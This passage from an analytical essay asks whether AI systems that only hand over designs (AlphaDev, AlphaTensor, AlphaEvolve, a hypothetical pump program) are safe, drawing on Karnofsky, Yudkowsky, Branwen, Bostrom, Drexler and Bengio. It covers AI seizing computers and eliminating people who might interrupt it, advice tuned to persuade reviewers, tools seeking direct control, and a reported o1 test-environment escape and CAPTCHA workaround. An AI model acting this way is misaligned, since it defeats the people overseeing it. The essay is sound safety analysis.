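Google could replace the scheduling formula with an update, but it can't change the wiring of a finished chip. Engineers can sometimes write software that avoids a faulty circuit, though it usually runs slower. That would be difficult here, because the circuit is part of the unit that multiplies matrices, which is the chip's main job.

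The fault would also be in every copy of the chip. Google's eighth-generation TPUs can be linked in groups of up to 9,600, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026). Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google's AI computing business, says in Network World's *Q&A* that design starts two or more years ahead and that chips launched years ago are still almost fully in use. His colleague Amin Vahdat mentioned a six-year life cycle in an interview reported by 张 in *谷歌AI基建主管谈*.

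So the checks have to come before manufacture. Novikov and colleagues say that any such change must pass "robust verification methods", which they don't name, and that TPU designers confirmed this one was correct. For a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255, a computer can try all 65,536 pairs. Two 32-bit inputs have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations, too many to test, so designers of larger circuits use programs that try to prove mathematically that the old and new versions always give the same output.

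The software that turns Verilog into a detailed circuit independently found the same saving at a later stage. This is good evidence that the bits were unnecessary, but it also means that the chip would probably have had the improvement without AlphaEvolve.

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in TPU design. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one of its circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. It is unclear whether he meant the same rewrite, and Google DeepMind doesn't describe the circuit or how it was checked. If it was a different, stranger circuit, the designers might have read every line of its Verilog without understanding why it worked, and would then have had to rely mainly on the proof that it did.

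## Is a system safe because it only hands over designs?

AlphaDev's short sorting routines are safe to adopt mainly because people can test them completely, and less because AlphaDev hands them over instead of installing them. A human decision to adopt a design offers much weaker protection when nobody can read or fully test it. The rate controller's safety comes instead from its limited output, a single number from 0 to 255 for each frame.

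### The argument and a hard case

The case for handing over designs has four premises:

1. A design has no effect until someone adopts it.
2. Reviewers can tell a good design from a harmful one.
3. They are free to refuse it, and sometimes do.
4. People can undo the adoption.

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev are easy cases. For a hard one, suppose a search agent designs a program to run a city's 40 water pumps. In a simulator, the program uses 15 percent less energy than the old one, but it has two million instructions, and no engineer can follow how it works.

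| Premise | AlphaTensor's formulas | AlphaDev's short sorting routines | Pump program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect before adoption | yes, apart from timing runs | yes, apart from test runs | yes, if the search stays in the simulator |
| Reviewers can judge it | yes for exact arithmetic, with a separate analysis for rounding | yes for correct sorting, less so for speed in other people's programs | only by sampling |
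| Reviewers can refuse | yes | yes, and they narrowed its use | in principle, but the city wants the savings |
| People can undo it | yes, program by program | yes, but slowly | the program yes, a flooded street no |

### Karnofsky's tools

The best-known version of the argument comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) and concerns AI far more capable than any of these systems. At the time, Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the institute was a research group that worried about AI more intelligent than people. He objected that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

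According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the answer for a person, while the agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one to the driver, who can ignore it.

AlphaDev finds a program and reports it. A programmer could turn AlphaDev into an agent by adding a few lines that install each new routine. The rate controller could likewise become a tool if it printed its 150 QPs for an engineer to approve. This supports Karnofsky's claim that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, but it also means that a programmer needs very little code to turn a system that advises into one that acts.

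Karnofsky thought tools were the natural default, because practically all software could run that way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year with counterexamples. A computer reallocates memory without its user's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's. The rate controller is another example, so Yudkowsky was right on this point.

### A search can act before it hands anything over

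The searches behind AlphaDev and AlphaTensor had effects before anyone saw a result, because the researchers ran some candidate algorithms on real chips to time them.

Karnofsky's tool normally works from fixed data, but he allows it a predetermined, safe set of simple actions for collecting more. AlphaDev's test runs fit that description. A candidate sorting routine can load, copy, compare and store values, and in some versions jump to another instruction. No combination of these steps opens a network connection, so a bad candidate could at worst crash or stall the test.

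AlphaDev can only combine the instructions in its game, whereas a general-purpose agent that writes and runs its own commands could reach real outside systems if its isolation failed during a test.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two risks of telling software only what counts as success and leaving it to find a solution. The solution may meet the criterion in a way that nobody wanted. The search itself can also cause trouble if the software is sophisticated enough to plan it, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. Bostrom suggests that very capable software might plan to begin by acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt it. It could do this before handing over any design.

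AlphaDev illustrates only the milder of these two problems. The 26-instruction program that sorts every list of 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1 would have met a badly chosen criterion. But AlphaDev's search cannot express a plan for acquiring computers, because programmers wrote the search procedure and every move in the game adds one instruction to a program.

This protection comes from how Mankowitz and colleagues built the game, not from who adopts the result. A search agent that wrote scripts to run its own experiments would lose it, even if it still only handed over designs. Bostrom concludes that it might be better to build such a powerful system openly as an agent, because its programmers could then see more easily which criteria determine its output. That advice matters little for AlphaDev, because its criteria are already explicit in its score.

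### Can reviewers recognise a harmful design?

Review works best when a design is much easier to check than to find, as with AlphaTensor's schemes, which a short program can check almost instantly.

The pump program has no such check. If each of the 40 pumps can be on or off, there are $2^{40}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. For two successive moments there are about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, not counting water levels. Engineers can test only a sample of these in the simulator, and the sample may miss rare failures. Handing over the design then differs little from installing a trained network, because in both cases people approve something they can't read based on test results.

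Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky gives two examples of how hard it is for a system to explain its design. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If a future system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

Yudkowsky points out that if programmers required explanations that people understand, the system would have to choose its words partly by modelling the reader, which makes the explanation another thing to optimise. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Stuart Armstrong's related worry that a summary might leave out a serious drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light.

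Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, has a partial answer. He argues that very capable AI could take the form of many bounded services instead of one general agent, and that developers can choose what they optimise advice for. Let $a$ be the chance that a client accepts a piece of advice, and $V$ the expected value of the result if the client does. A developer can make the system maximise

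$$a \times V \qquad\text{or just}\qquad V.$$

Suppose design A is worth 10 if the client uses it, and a plain description persuades half of all clients to use it. Design B is worth 7, but a glowing description persuades 90 percent. The left-hand score is 5 for A and 6.3 for B, so the system recommends the worse design because more clients can be persuaded to use it. The right-hand score is higher for A, and persuading clients does not raise it.

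AlphaDev's score rewards correctness and speed, and doesn't depend on whether Louis Dionne will accept the patch. A company could accidentally start rewarding acceptance, for instance by retraining a code-writing system on which of its patches reviewers had accepted. The system would then learn partly to write code that looks good to reviewers, as well as code that is good. Branwen mentions a similar problem with OpenAI's language models, whose human raters easily fell for fluent but wrong answers.

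If developers compete for customers, Drexler expects the market to favour appealing advice over good advice, and he doesn't claim that the right-hand score will prevail. Even honest advice can cause harm, since people may want something that turns out badly.

Another option is to demand a mathematical proof along with the design. That works for AlphaTensor, where the finished game proves that the algorithm is correct. But Karnofsky, discussing proofs that a superintelligent AI's goals are safe, warns that a proof may be wrong or may use the wrong definition of safety. He quotes a comment that both still happen in cryptography after decades of research. For example, a proof that the pump program never raises the pressure above 8 bar would be little help if the city's oldest pipes burst at 6 bar.

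### An AI that explains instead of acting

AlphaDev hands over designs, but it is still an agent inside its own game, where it chooses moves to earn a reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that wouldn't pursue goals even internally.

The system would combine a world model, which would generate theories that explain the available data, with a second part that would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The system's training objective would not depend on interactions with the real world, so changing the world would not help the system meet that objective.

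A prediction can still influence events. A widely trusted forecast that a candidate will lose an election could keep the candidate's supporters at home. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect.

One proposal is to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. It would estimate the probability of various harms before an agent acts, and block the action if the risk was too high. Reviewers might similarly use it to estimate how likely the pump program is to burst a pipe in its first year. That would help most with designs they can't judge by reading.

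The acceptable risk per action has to depend on how often the agent acts. Suppose a guardrail allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm. If a service takes 100 million actions a day, all just below that limit, it will cause nearly 100 harmful events a day on average.

Bengio and colleagues describe a research plan for Scientist AI. They argue that the system would get safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing would bring the system closer to it. If they are right, that would be an advantage over systems that get better at misleading people as they improve. But a reviewer who relies on the guardrail still has to trust its probabilities, and can't tell from a probability alone whether it is wrong. The reviewer can use past forecasts to check whether the probabilities are reliable in familiar situations,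 but those forecasts are weaker evidence for a design unlike anything that came before.

### How free are people to refuse?

The libc++ reviewers had little reason to accept a change they didn't like. They limited AlphaDev's routines to simple comparison rules, and the project later withdrew two other changes to std::sort. The people who run the city's pumps would find it harder to refuse a change they didn't like, especially if the council had already put the 15 percent saving in its budget.

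Branwen argues that pressures such as the need for speed will push people to let tools act. If a person takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. The delay would be much worse for rate control. If an engineer needed five seconds to approve each frame's QP, a five-second clip with 150 frames would take 12.5 minutes.

Trust has a similar effect. The more often a tool is right, the less carefully people check it, and they may eventually lose the skill to correct it. The operators of Google's cooling system asked for the system to control the cooling directly because following its advice took too much effort. Branwen would presumably count that as support for his argument, although Google added safeguards at the same time.

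A tool might even recommend that it be allowed to act directly. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical tool that has to find the best plan using its controller's resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. If the pump system recommended that it control the pumps directly, the operators might have good reasons to agree, but they would give up the chance to review its later decisions.

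Drexler accepts that speed will favour giving AI systems direct control of what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. He thinks people can keep control of strategic decisions, which are less urgent and have higher stakes. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them without losing much time. Choosing a QP is a tactical decision, while YouTube's decision to install the controller was strategic.

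The pressure to remove human reviewers is weaker for designs that are used many times than Branwen's argument suggests. The review of AlphaDev's patch took ten weeks, but it happened only once, so it adds practically no time per sort. Having a person approve QPs would take time on every frame. The pressure therefore depends mostly on whether one review covers many uses, and it returns when a search agent produces thousands of designs.

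Branwen also thinks that agents will be more capable than tools, because they can choose what to examine and learn from the results. An agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev only hand over designs, but they have much of this advantage because they learned by acting in a simulated game. This kind of learning needs a good simulator. If nobody can build one for the pumps, a system that experiments on the real network may learn things that no tool could.

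Operators who had kept the old pump program might need only minutes to withdraw the new one. But that wouldn't repair a burst main, and after five years few staff might remember how to run the pumps without the new program. This loss of skill makes a design harder to withdraw as well as harder to judge.

### Safety from a narrow action

The rate controller does not meet the premise about adoption at all, because each QP takes effect as soon as the network picks it. It is still fairly safe, because even if someone tampered with the network so that it always picked 0 or always picked 255, the worst direct result would be a huge file or a terrible picture.

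Bengio and colleagues suggest reducing the risk from agents by limiting what they can do, what they know, and how far ahead they plan. The rate controller is limited in all three ways, because it chooses one number at a time, receives only statistics about a clip, and finishes when the clip ends.

Limiting a system to a narrow action has a great advantage over review, because it works even if nobody notices the fault. The limit holds whatever the network computes, including on videos unlike any in the tests, whereas review gives no protection against a fault the reviewer overlooks.

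A narrow set of actions also protects AlphaDev's users. C++ code is a much broader kind of output than a QP, and can in principle delete files or send data over a network. But in its game, AlphaDev can only write sorting routines that move and compare values. AlphaEvolve can write far more varied code, and the limit applies later, when the code is used. For example, its scheduling formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable.

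| | Review | Narrow action |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on | someone who can recognise a harmful output | engineers who know what every permitted action can do |
| With an unreadable system | gets much weaker | works equally well |
| Typical failure | a fault that nobody thought to look for | permitted actions that are harmful in context or add up |
| With more uses | one review covers them all | the limit applies to each use, so the total harm can grow |

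The number of options is a poor measure of how narrow a system is. The important measure is the worst that any permitted choice can do. A controller that set the chlorine level in a city's drinking water on a scale from 0 to 255 would have as many choices as the rate controller, but it could poison people.

Actions that are harmless individually can also add up to serious harm. In August 2012 a faulty software installation caused Knight Capital, an American trading firm, to send millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Each was an ordinary order to buy or sell shares, so a limit on the type of action would have allowed them all, but a limit on the total value of orders per minute could have prevented most of the loss. Branwen uses the case to show how hard it is for people to intervene when a system trades that fast.

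A limit also doesn't show whether the system is doing its job well. Every QP in the badly compressed slideshows was within the allowed range, so a range check could not have caught the problem. A reviewer looking at the finished video would have seen it at once.

Finally, people can give a system with a narrow role more to control. By 2023 MuZero had begun to help decide how the encoder groups frames, because that saved more bits. The result was still only a video file, so the worst outcome barely changed. But the same commercial incentive would apply to a controller for pumps or vehicles, and engineers would have to reassess the worst outcome each time they gave it something new to control.

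On balance, restricting a system's actions protects against disasters better than review does, provided that engineers understand the permitted actions and limit their total effect. Review is better at finding outputs that are permitted but poor. The city could use both. Mechanical valves that open at 5 bar would protect the old pipes from excess pressure even if the program failed in a way nobody had foreseen, and engineers could test whether the program saved energy. The valves wouldn't help if the program left a hospital without water, so the city would need a separate limit for that.

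### What the narrow systems can't show

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev show that a search agent can produce useful designs that people can check without trusting the agent, but they are poor evidence about whether a more capable system would deceive its reviewers. AlphaDev has no information about reviewers and no move that could influence them, so it would have behaved the same way whether or not capable systems tend to deceive.

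Critics of tool AI expect the danger to appear as systems improve. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its two examples are OpenAI models. One, o1, escaped its test environment to fix broken tests, and another came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs.

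Both examples involve language models with broad knowledge. Training also made AlphaDev much more effective, but only at adding instructions to a program. So better performance doesn't always bring more initiative, and the breadth of what a system knows and can do seems to matter a great deal. A defender of tools could reply that developers should keep their systems narrow.

Drexler expects great demand for design systems that can model the outside world, make plans and discuss them with people, so excluding such systems would mean giving up a lot. He notes that these same features worry Bostrom, and proposes dividing the work among components. One would turn a client's wishes into a specification, another would generate and test designs, and none would have the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. AlphaDev resembles the component that generates and tests designs.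 Its success shows that this component can work well, but provides little evidence about the ones that would talk to the client.

Researchers could test that part more directly by planting known faults in a set of designs, having a capable system write a persuasive explanation for each design, and counting how many faults reviewers find with and without the explanations. If the explanations made reviewers miss more faults, a human decision on each design would be a weaker safeguard than it appears.
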